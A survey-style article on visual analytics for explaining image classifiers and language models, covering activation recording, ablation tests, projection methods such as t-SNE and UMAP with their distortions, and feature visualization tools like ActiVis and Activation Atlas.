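# Visual analytics for explaining image classifiers and language models, and what carries over to reinforcement learning

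## What visual analytics adds to explaining a trained model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers that feed one another, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each class in an image classifier or for each possible next word in a text predictor. People can read the input and the output, but the numbers in between, the network's inner representation, have no labels, and there are thousands or millions of them for a single input.

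In *Visual Analytics*, Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) defined visual analytics as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualization to support understanding, reasoning and decisions about very large and complex data. They wanted algorithms to do what they can do reliably, and a human analyst to do the rest and set the direction. Ordinary charting, they wrote, often involves no analysis task or advanced algorithm. Applied to a neural network, visual analytics means software that records activations on many inputs, condenses them by clustering or averaging, and displays the result in linked views, which are several charts of the same data where a selection made in one is highlighted in all of them.

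### Explaining a model after the fact

These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the analyst derives them from a trained model without changing it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) contrasts them with transparency, which can mean that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties, such as converging to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation is less demanding, because a written justification, a heatmap over the input or a list of similar past cases can give people useful information without revealing how the model works.

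The main argument for explaining a model post hoc is that it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, since nobody has to simplify the model first. Lipton also doubted that the alternatives are as transparent as people suppose. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too complex for anyone to understand, and its weights can be fragile. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The argument against post-hoc explanations is that they can be plausible but wrong, especially if someone has tuned them to satisfy the people who asked for them.

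Even a highly accurate model still needs an explanation. Lipton recounts a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care, and measuring the model's accuracy on held-out records would not have revealed the problem.

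### What each kind of network exposes

The architecture determines what an analyst can record. A convolutional network, long the standard image classifier, slides small learned filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, which are high where a patch of the image matches the filter's pattern. A filter and its grid together make up a channel. Because the grid keeps the image's spatial layout, each activation corresponds to a location in the image.

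A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next as its memory. At step *t*, it computes the new hidden state *h*ₜ from the input *x*ₜ and the previous hidden state *h*ₜ₋₁. Older text predictors relied on this memory. Recording the hidden state gives one vector per step, or equivalently one curve over time for each hidden unit.

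Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention heads compute weights that determine how much information each token position receives from the others. An analyst can save a table of these weights for every head, along with a vector of activations for every token at every layer.

A reinforcement learning agent uses one of these networks to act in an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, its policy selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase total future reward. The record of an episode therefore contains observations, actions and rewards as well as activations, in time order. It can be hard to tell which actions led to a reward. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) gives the example of a car that receives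 a penalty when it hits a wall, although the steering mistake happened some moments earlier.

### From a wrong label to a tested explanation

The procedure is much the same for all four. In *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a chain in which software "listens" to part of the model by capturing its signals, an algorithm turns those signals into ordinary data, and people explore the data with standard charts and interactions. A mistake by an image classifier can illustrate the chain. The example comes from BLUFF, a system that La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) use as an illustration in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*. An attacker alters a photograph of a giant panda, and the network labels it an armadillo.

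The analyst first runs the network on the altered photograph and, for comparison, on the original. If **x** is the image and *f*⁽ˡ⁾ is the computation in layer *l*, the network sets **a**⁽⁰⁾ = **x** and then computes **a**⁽ˡ⁾ = *f*⁽ˡ⁾(**a**⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) layer by layer, up to the output **a**⁽ᴸ⁾. The analyst saves each **a**⁽ˡ⁾. A layer of 512 channels, each with a 14-by-14 grid, adds about 100,000 numbers per photograph, which is too many to read directly.

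One simple way to summarise the activations is to average them within each channel, subtract the original image's average from the altered image's, and rank the channels by the difference. BLUFF draws a flow diagram through the layers, showing only the neurons and connections whose behaviour changes significantly under attack. Hovering over a neuron shows the dataset images and synthetic images that activate it most strongly, from which the analyst can guess what it responds to.

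Suppose the largest increase belongs to a channel for which the images that activate it most strongly all contain scales or bony plates. An obvious hypothesis, so far based only on observation, is that the attack excites a detector for armour, which pushes the output towards "armadillo".

The analyst can test the hypothesis by editing the input, for instance by brushing out the region where the channel is active, and checking whether the label changes. The analyst can also edit the network by ablation, setting the channel to zero and running the same image again. As a control, the analyst can zero another channel that is about equally active. If the label returns to "panda" when the suspected channel is zeroed but not when the control channel is, the result supports the hypothesis. If "armadillo" persists, the suspected channel may not have contributed to the error, or other channels may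 carry the same information, and the analyst goes back to the charts.

### Why a visible pattern is only a hypothesis

The test matters because two quantities can rise together when neither affects the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply to neural networks the "causal ladder" of Judea Pearl, which separates questions of association, intervention and counterfactual outcome. Their running example is refusal in a language model. Let *y* record whether the model refuses a request, and let **h** be the activations at some layer. An association means that knowing **h** changes the odds of refusal:

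*p*(*y* | **h**) ≠ *p*(*y*).

That shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not whether the layer helps produce the refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other property of the prompt that influences both **h** and, by a separate route, the answer. In that case **h** would predict refusal well, even though changing **h** would not affect whether the model refuses.

An intervention overwrites the activations with a chosen value **h̃** and lets the rest of the computation run. The analyst then compares *p*(*y* | do(**h** := **h̃**)) with the ordinary rate *p*(*y*). A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the analyst has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

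The panda question is whether the classifier would have labeled the same image correctly with the channel turned off. Because the classifier is already trained, the analyst can answer this counterfactual by rerunning the image with the channel off. Joshi and colleagues' caution applies to any claims the analyst then makes about other images.

Class selectivity is a well-studied example of a striking pattern that failed such tests. Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest, which makes them look important on a chart. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments in which researchers silenced neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. Silencing most neurons had little effect, and a neuron's class selectivity did not correlate strongly with the size of the loss. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early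 training* (2023) similarly reports that in a fully trained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random.

Ablating units in a trained network cannot settle whether a network benefits from having selective units at all. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe how they addressed this by training networks with an added penalty on selectivity. Selectivity, the feature that is easiest to see, was mostly dispensable in these networks, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

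Interventions also require many experiments and human labour to annotate the outputs, as Joshi and colleagues point out. This may be part of the reason why so many visual analytics systems only let users view data. Of the 67 systems that La Rosa and colleagues surveyed, 37 let users browse recorded data without changing anything, 20 let them edit the input, and only 10 let them edit the model's inner values, such as activations or attention weights. The survey counted six systems that supported verifying a hypothesis as well as exploring for one.

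### Who uses the systems and what they display

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, an early survey of the field by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), sorted the work by why, who, what, how, when and where. It named three overlapping audiences: developers who build networks, users who apply existing ones, and non-experts, mostly learners. The tools displayed the network's architecture, learned weights, single units, whole layers as points in a high-dimensional space, and aggregate statistics. The best-known tool for developers was Google's TensorBoard, which plots training metrics and the computation graph. Facebook's engineers used ActiVis, which shows the neuron activations for one input beside those for a subset of the data. Few tools for developers had been widely adopted at the time.

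A later survey by La Rosa and colleagues assigned each system to the least expert group able to use and fully understand it. Thirty systems suit "trainers", who apply known architectures to new problems, 27 suit "architects", who design new architectures, and the remaining 10 suit end users such as clinicians. The survey also sorted the systems by the kind of explanation they offer, with some systems counted under more than one kind.

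| Kind of explanation | Question it addresses | Systems, of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which parts of the input contributed to this output? | 40 |
| Learned features | What does this unit or layer respond to? | 22 |
| Model behaviour | How does the model react across a set of similar inputs? | 13 or 18 |
| Counterfactuals | What change to the input would alter the output? | 8 |
| Examples | Which training samples produce a similar response? | 7 |

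The survey gives two figures for model behaviour, 13 in its discussion of charts and 18 in its discussion of users. All ten end-user systems rely on feature attribution and none covers learned features or model behaviour, so displays of what a network's units have learned have so far been a tool for specialists.

Visual analytics tools that use a model's internal data are less common than the field's phrase for its work, "opening the black box", suggests. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, 81 of them specific to deep learning, and found that almost all used a model's inputs and outputs, while only some used the data in between. For language models, *ConceptViz* (2025) distinguishes systems that display inner representations from systems that vary the prompt and analyse the output.

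Wu and colleagues examined 331 figures from 128 papers published between 2010 and 2024 at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, and its visual analytics track. Model outputs featured in 93.8% of the papers, and evaluating performance was the main purpose. Fewer papers covered a model's structure or its momentary activations, but they drew more citations than their number would predict, after adjusting for years since publication. Such work became more common after 2017 and has declined recently.

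Language models assigned many of the labels in that analysis. On hand-coded papers, they scored 0.848 out of 1 at identifying which part of a model a figure displays. Errors on that scale should not overturn a lead as large as 93.8%. The citation result is less certain, because a few famous papers could account for it. The recent decline may partly reflect research moving to machine learning conferences, which the corpus leaves out and where much of the work on the internals of language models appears.

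That research still uses visual analytics. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces visual analytics from early displays of hidden states and attention to current tools for sparse autoencoder features. These features are learned directions in a model's activation space, and only a few are active on any input. A typical set holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so researchers have language models write and grade the explanations. DECODE has a person check the results. Its intended users are interpretability researchers who already know the usual defects of such features, an even narrower audience than La Rosa and colleagues' architects.

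### The open case of agents with memory

Most of this work has been on image classifiers and text predictors. When Jaunet and colleagues introduced DRLViz, an interface for inspecting an agent's memory, they judged that post-hoc visual analytics had shown promising results on image classification and text prediction but was still under-explored for reinforcement learning agents with memory. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues listed 67 systems, five of them devoted to games, a common setting for such agents.

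The panda procedure assumes one input and one output, which is part of the difficulty. An agent that moves through a building sees only what is in front of it, and a left turn now may depend on an object that left its field of view many steps ago. The analyst has to examine a stretch of the episode to explain a single action, often with no reward nearby to indicate whether the action was good. La Rosa and colleagues add that no single kind of explanation, such as feature attribution, can reconstruct an agent's policy, because the policy draws on past experience and often on expected future outcomes. It is an open question which techniques built for classifiers and text predictors still work on such an agent, and which need the whole episode to explain anything.

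## Mapping hidden vectors onto a plane

A hidden layer of 1,000 units turns each image into 1,000 activations. An analyst can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, where images with similar activations lie close together. Visual analytics systems display this space using a projection, an algorithm that gives each point a position on a plane and is designed to preserve some of the original structure. The result is a scatter plot with one dot per image.

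Analysts usually colour the dots by class. The algorithm normally isn't given the class labels, so if dots of one colour cluster together, the layer's activations contain information about that class. An analyst can draw a loop around a cluster, or select a red dot among blue ones, and look at the corresponding images to work out what they share.

How far to trust the picture depends on the algorithm, because a flat map generally can't preserve all the distances between vectors. For example, eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane.

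### PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and uses the two as axes. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so an analyst can see which units contribute to it. PCA also produces the same map every time for the same data, which is one reason *Embedding Comparator* (2019), a tool for comparing two sets of vectors, uses it by default. But clusters that differ only along a discarded direction overlap on the map.

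PCA mainly keeps dissimilar points apart, but analysts often care more about which points are neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that concentrates on neighbours. t-SNE centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width *σ*ᵢ on each vector **x**ᵢ. It then computes the probability that **x**ᵢ would pick **x**ⱼ as its neighbour if it picked in proportion to the height of the curve:

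*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ₖ‖² / 2*σ*ᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every point *k* other than *i*.

The user controls the widths through the perplexity, which is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* is the entropy of point *i*'s probabilities in bits. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point, and typical values lie between 5 and 50. For every point, the algorithm searches for the width that produces the chosen perplexity, so the curves are narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones. It then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair into one joint probability, *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j* | *i*) + *p*(*i* | *j*)) / (2*n*), where *n* is the number of points. This gives even an outlier some influence on the map.

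On the plane, where point *i* has position **y**ᵢ, t-SNE uses a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖**y**ₖ − **y**ₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of distinct points. This curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The reason for the mismatch is what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. The volume of a ball grows with the radius to the power of the dimension, so a ten-dimensional space has far more room at moderate distances than a plane does. With a Gaussian on both sides, the many weak attractions between moderately distant points crush the clusters together in the middle of the map. The slower curve lets a moderate distance in the data become a large one on the map, which opens up gaps. Some of the white space in a t-SNE map therefore comes from the method.

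The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the *q* values match the *p* values:

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ).

Placing two close neighbours far apart costs a lot, because *p*ᵢⱼ is large and *q*ᵢⱼ small. Placing two unrelated points close together costs little. The gradient shows how the dots move:

∂*C*/∂**y**ᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ)(**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ) / (1 + ‖**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²).

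Each pair of dots behaves as if joined by a spring that pulls them together when *p*ᵢⱼ exceeds *q*ᵢⱼ and pushes them apart when *p*ᵢⱼ is smaller. Different runs can settle in different arrangements.

On handwritten digits, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods well. When van der Maaten and Hinton classified each digit by its nearest neighbour, the error was 5.75% using the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% using only the two map coordinates. They warned that t-SNE might do worse on data with many more independent directions of variation, such as faces.

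### Why a gap is not a distance

A small example shows what t-SNE discards. Suppose every Gaussian has width 1, vectors A and B are at distance 1 from each other, and C is at distance 10 from both. The Gaussian centred on A has height exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 at B and exp(−50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²² at C. The probability of choosing B as A's neighbour is therefore almost exactly 1, and the probability of choosing C is about 3 × 10⁻²². The same holds for B with the roles swapped. C is equally far from A and B, so each is chosen as its neighbour with probability 1/2. With *n* = 3, the joint probabilities are 1/3 for the pair AB and 1/12 each for AC and BC.

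If C moves to distance 20, the probability that A picks C drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁷, but C still picks A and B with probability 1/2 each. The joint probabilities remain 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12 to more than twenty decimal places. The layout depends on the data only through these numbers, so the same map fits both cases. For example, a map with A and B at distance 1 and C at distance √7 ≈ 2.6 from each reproduces the probabilities almost exactly. An analyst cannot tell from the gap on that map whether the true distance was 10 or 20.

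Using perplexity to set the widths does not help. There are only two points besides A, so fixing the entropy also fixes A's two probabilities, no matter how far away C is.

### What UMAP changes

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), the main alternative to t-SNE, starts from a graph. It connects each vector to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each connection the weight exp(−(*d* − *ρ*)/*σ*), where *d* is the distance to that neighbour and *ρ* is the distance to the nearest one. The connection to the nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1. In the three-vector example, C's connections would have weight 1 whether the distance was 10 or 20, so the gaps in a UMAP plot are no easier to interpret than those in a t-SNE plot.

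The objective also differs. If *v* is the weight of a pair in the graph and *w* its similarity on the map, UMAP minimizes the cross-entropy

Σ [*v* log(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))].

The first term pulls neighbours together, and the second penalizes pairs that are close on the map but are not neighbours in the data. UMAP is fast because it does not normalize over all pairs and so can work on small random samples of them. McInnes and colleagues mapped 70,000 handwritten digits in 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 seconds for a standard t-SNE program and 292 for a faster variant.

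McInnes and colleagues also argued that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, though they recommended other methods where that arrangement matters most. In their tests, UMAP's maps changed less than t-SNE's when part of the data was removed. Some of that stability may come from the starting positions, which UMAP computes from the graph, and a stable map can still be distorted. The min-dist setting controls how tightly the dots pack together. They consider it essentially aesthetic, so a compact cluster on a UMAP plot may reflect the setting as much as the data.

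### The layers of an image classifier before and after training

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) used t-SNE to examine how training changes a network's layers. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, on three standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). For each map, they plotted 2,000 test images as dots and computed the "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a dot's six nearest dots that belong to its class.

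| Images | Network | Vectors on the map | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | raw pixels | 89.1% |
| MNIST | fully connected | last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% |
| MNIST | fully connected | last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% |
| SVHN | fully connected | last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% |
| SVHN | fully connected | first hidden layer, trained | 52.8% |
| SVHN | fully connected | last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% |
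| SVHN | convolutional | last hidden layer, trained | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | last hidden layer, trained | 53.4% |

Training improved the separation between classes, and later layers generally separated them better than earlier ones. But the untrained network already scored 83.8% on MNIST, because the digits are easy to tell apart and random weights preserve much of that structure. Well-separated clusters are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless the analyst also has the map from before training. A map that looks muddled doesn't show that a network has failed to learn, either, since the network correctly classified 78.7% of the images in the muddled-looking CIFAR-10 map.

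Rauber and colleagues made their most useful discovery by selecting clusters and looking at the images. Each house-number digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They guessed that this variation made the task harder for no benefit, so they retrained the networks on images filtered to keep only the edges. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and 0.65 for the convolutional one, and the double clusters disappeared. These results support their guess better than the map alone does, although the filter also removes colour and shading, which may account for part of the gain.

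Individual dots were also informative. The convolutional network misclassified only two of the training images on its map, and one of them was mislabeled in the dataset.

The same paper also maps units instead of images, placing units close together if their activations correlate strongly, whether positively or negatively. The units that best distinguished the digit 8 were scattered across the map before training and next to each other afterwards. One unit in the house-number network was active mainly for dark 3s on light backgrounds, which form only one of the two clusters of 3s.

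Comparing maps of several layers takes care because t-SNE can rearrange whole clusters after a small change in the data. Rauber and colleagues started every layer's map from the layout of the first layer and drew lines linking each image's successive positions. To follow training, they put the activations from several stages into a single map. *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers* (Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad, 2020) also addresses keeping the space stable between layers. The same problem arises whenever vectors form a sequence, as in maps of game-playing agents or of an agent's memory.

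### Interactive maps

Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) made this kind of exploration widely available in *Embedding Projector*. An embedding maps inputs, such as words or images, to vectors. Through informal interviews with colleagues at Google, the team found that people wanted to inspect a point's neighbours, see the overall layout and find meaningful directions in the space. Their web application, also built into Google's TensorFlow software, offered PCA and t-SNE in two or three dimensions. Clicking a dot listed its nearest neighbours and their distances. Users could colour dots by any column of the data, show the images themselves in place of dots, or project a selection again on its own. They could also save a view, including its t-SNE coordinates, so that colleagues would see the same map.

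To choose a direction, a user typed two search terms. The tool averaged the vectors matching each term and used the difference between the averages as an axis. Unlike t-SNE's axes, such an axis has a known meaning. On a collection of short email phrases, this method revealed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in a full stop and those ending in an exclamation mark.

Newer viewers mostly add linked views and the capacity to show more points. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), an open-source tool, draws millions of points in real time beside charts of their metadata. In one example, a user filters 196,630 wine reviews by country and score, then opens an outlier to read the review.

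*LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) lets a user circle a cluster on a UMAP plot and has GPT-5-mini describe how it differs from the rest. Descriptions were most reliable when the model received summary statistics instead of raw rows. Even then, it did not detect that one cluster of penguins contained several species. The tests used tables with named columns, such as body mass and flipper length. Hidden units have no such names, so for hidden vectors the method would need to work from the inputs that produced them.

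### Misreadings and how to catch them

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested t-SNE on artificial data with known structure in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE's adaptive widths expand dense clusters and shrink sparse ones.

Distances between clusters were unreliable too. In a test with three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 showed the layout well, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the tested perplexities worked. Real data often contain clusters of different sizes, and there may be no single perplexity that suits them all.

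Clusters can also appear in pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, and the t-SNE map showed pronounced clumps at perplexity 2. At perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly, which is closer to the truth. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP also produces spurious structure from uniformly random points when the number of neighbours is low.

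The basic remedy is to make several maps, with different perplexities and random starts, and to run each until the layout stops changing. Starting from a PCA layout can help preserve the large-scale arrangement. Agreement between maps is not enough, because they may all share the same distortion. To claim that two clusters are far apart, an analyst should measure the distance between the original activation vectors. For a suspected cluster, the analyst can check whether its members are also one another's nearest neighbours in the original space, and whether similar clumps appear after shuffling each unit's activations across the images.

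The problem has continued despite these warnings. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jeon and colleagues titled *Stop misusing t-SNE and UMAP for visual analytics*.

### Measuring the distortion

Rauber and colleagues recommended scoring each projection with a quality metric, then discarding poor maps and relying on the patterns in good ones. That advice now looks too optimistic. Alexandru Telea, one of the four researchers, also co-wrote *Necessary but not sufficient*, a 2025 paper on the limitations of such metrics.

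*How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) shows that some scores depend on the size of the map. In the three-vector example, the map with distances 1 and √7 has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of essentially zero. Doubling every distance on it raises the divergence to about 0.015, although the map's shape stays the same.

Recent measures address specific ways of misreading a projection. The Gap Index, from *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026), addresses the white space that people can misread as distance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) uses precision and recall to investigate why expected clusters fail to appear. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tests how sensitive a projection is to perturbations, which matters when an analyst bases a hypothesis on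 a few outlying points.

*FADEx* (2026) combines distortion with attribution to explain a projection in terms of the data's features. For a table of penguins, the features are quantities such as body mass. For a hidden layer, they are the layer's units, so the analyst would still have to find out what each one responds to.

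## Finding what the units of an image classifier respond to

A projection shows which images produce similar activations in a layer, but not what any single unit responds to. An analyst can investigate this by looking up the dataset images that activate the unit most, averaging its activation over each class or other group of images, or synthesizing an image that activates it strongly. Each method yields only a guess about the unit's role. When researchers measured how good such guesses are, ordinary photographs helped more than synthesized images.

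### Top images and group averages

As in the panda example, the analyst can average a channel's grid of activations for an image **x** into one number, *f*(**x**). Software computes *f* for every image in a dataset and displays those with the highest values.

Photographs are easy to interpret, and the analyst can look further down the ranking to see what activates the channel moderately. The main problem is that things in photographs often appear together. If the top images all show fish in blue water, the channel could be responding to fish, water or the colour blue. Some top images may also be flukes. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) mentions this risk of fitting to noise, so for one neuron it shows a synthesized image as well as the top 48 test images. Both methods indicated that the neuron responds to faces.

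An analyst can summarise more of the data by averaging each unit's activation over all images of a class, or over any other subset. The averages can show that a unit is much more active for dogs than for cars, but they hide how much its activation varies within each group. An average of 0.5 could mean that every dog photograph produces 0.5, or that half of them produce 1 and the rest 0. In the second case, the unit may respond to something that only some dog photographs contain, such as grass. The ablation experiments on class-selective units also showed that a unit can have a high average for one class without the network needing it.

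### ActiVis at Facebook

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built *ActiVis*, an interface based on group averages, after design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Some liked to follow individual examples whose correct labels they knew. Others preferred to compare groups because their data had thousands of numerical features, which made single examples hard to interpret. An early version of ActiVis could show only one example at a time, so users could not make comparisons.

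The final version puts examples and groups in the same matrix. Each column is a neuron, each row is either one input or the average over a group, and darker circles mean stronger activations. Users can define groups by true label, predicted label, output score or any attribute of the data. For images, developers can use the output of an object detector to define groups, such as all photographs that contain dogs.

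The matrix is one of several linked views. The analyst starts with a diagram of the network and clicks a layer to open the matrix and a t-SNE map of that layer's activations. Hovering over a group's row highlights its dots on the map, and clicking a dot adds that input to the matrix. Another panel lists inputs by true class, with correctly classified ones on the left and errors on the right. The analyst can also sort the neurons by their average activation for one class, which makes it easier to see whether an input has that class's typical pattern.

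Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network that sorts questions into six categories. The instance panel shows that the network often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the "What is" questions. The group's row in the matrix has no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" questions. The same steps would work for photographs.

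Facebook deployed ActiVis on its internal machine learning platform. To use it, a developer had to add three function calls to a model's code. Developers could choose which layers to record, because recording all of them would take too much time and storage. The interface displayed about 1,000 inputs by default, but the group averages could cover millions.

The evidence that ActiVis helped people is limited. Three employees used it on their own text models in one-hour sessions. One noticed that some neurons never activated and decided to change the training settings. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the change improved the model.

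### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization doesn't need a dataset at all. Training a network keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) gives the objective as

**x**\* = argmax [*f*(**x**) − *λR*(**x**)],

where *f* is the activation of the chosen unit, *R* is a regularizer that penalizes unnatural images, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

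**x** ← **x** + *η* (∂*f*/∂**x** − *λ* ∂*R*/∂**x**).

The gradient ∂*f*/∂**x** has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and the entry is positive if raising that value would increase the activation. The step size is *η*. The search may end at a local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different results.

The simplest case is a unit that multiplies the pixels by weights **w** and adds up the products, so that *f*(**x**) = **w** · **x**. Its gradient is **w** everywhere, and without a penalty the pixel values would grow forever. If *R* is the squared length of **x**, the gradient of the objective is **w** − 2*λ***x**, which is zero at **x**\* = **w**/(2*λ*). The synthesized image is therefore a scaled copy of the unit's weights. In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, and there is no such formula.

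Limiting the size of the pixel values isn't enough for a deep network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the standard account of the method, shows that unregularized optimization produces images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. These images resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. This seems to happen partly because many networks skip positions or pool neighbouring values between layers, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah and colleagues didn't have a full explanation.

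They sorted the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This removes noise, but also weakens real edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a separate generative model considers realistic. The results look best, but it may be unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

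Olah and colleagues mostly used random transformations and represented the image by its frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels. They ran 2,560 steps per image.

Olah and colleagues favour synthesis mainly because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If a channel responds to fish and not to water, adding water to the image does not increase the channel's activation. However, one synthesized image may show only part of what the unit responds to. One channel's image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, so fur texture seemed a better guess. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. *Multifaceted Feature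 Visualization* (2016) had also sought varied images for each unit, by starting the search from different clusters on a t-SNE map.

Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded from such cases that single neurons may not be the right units of meaning. They suggested looking at combinations of neurons, or directions in activation space, although they had almost no idea which ones to choose.

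### Activation Atlas

One way to choose combinations of units is to take those that real images produce. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) for InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They ran one million training images through the network and picked one random position in a layer's grid for each image. The activations of all the channels at that position form a vector, with 512 entries for example, that describes one patch of the image.

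The next step was to project the million vectors onto a plane with UMAP and lay a grid over the map. For each cell, Carter and colleagues averaged the original vectors of the points inside it and synthesized an image to match the average. If **v** is the average and **h** is the vector that the synthesized image produces, they maximized

(**h** · **v**)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖**h**‖ ‖**v**‖)ⁿ.

This objective is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between them. An image scores higher when it activates the channels in the right proportions, not just when it activates a few of them strongly. The software also uses gradients to estimate which class each cell supports most, and labels the cell with that class.

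The result is a zoomable map of small pictures. Across the map of a middle layer, animal heads gradually change to fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and water. To examine one class, the analyst can fade out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", the remaining cells in one layer show windows, cranes and water.

Carter and colleagues tested some of their observations by editing images. When they compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They guessed that the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the intended class in about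 2 of 5 images. They also tried patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come from covering up the original object.

This is better evidence than the atlas alone provides, because the researchers got the idea for the edits from the map and then tried them. But they picked the examples by hand, tested only one network, and didn't find a working patch for every comparison. The edits also don't prove that stitching and teeth share a detector, because they change the input rather than the supposed detector.

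UMAP can place dissimilar vectors in the same cell of the atlas, and their average may then match no patch of any real image. Clustering the original vectors would reduce this risk, but Carter and colleagues found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. Different UMAP settings or grid sizes produce different atlases. Similar features also appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, which makes the layers hard to compare, and comparing two networks is even harder.

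### How well people can predict a unit's response

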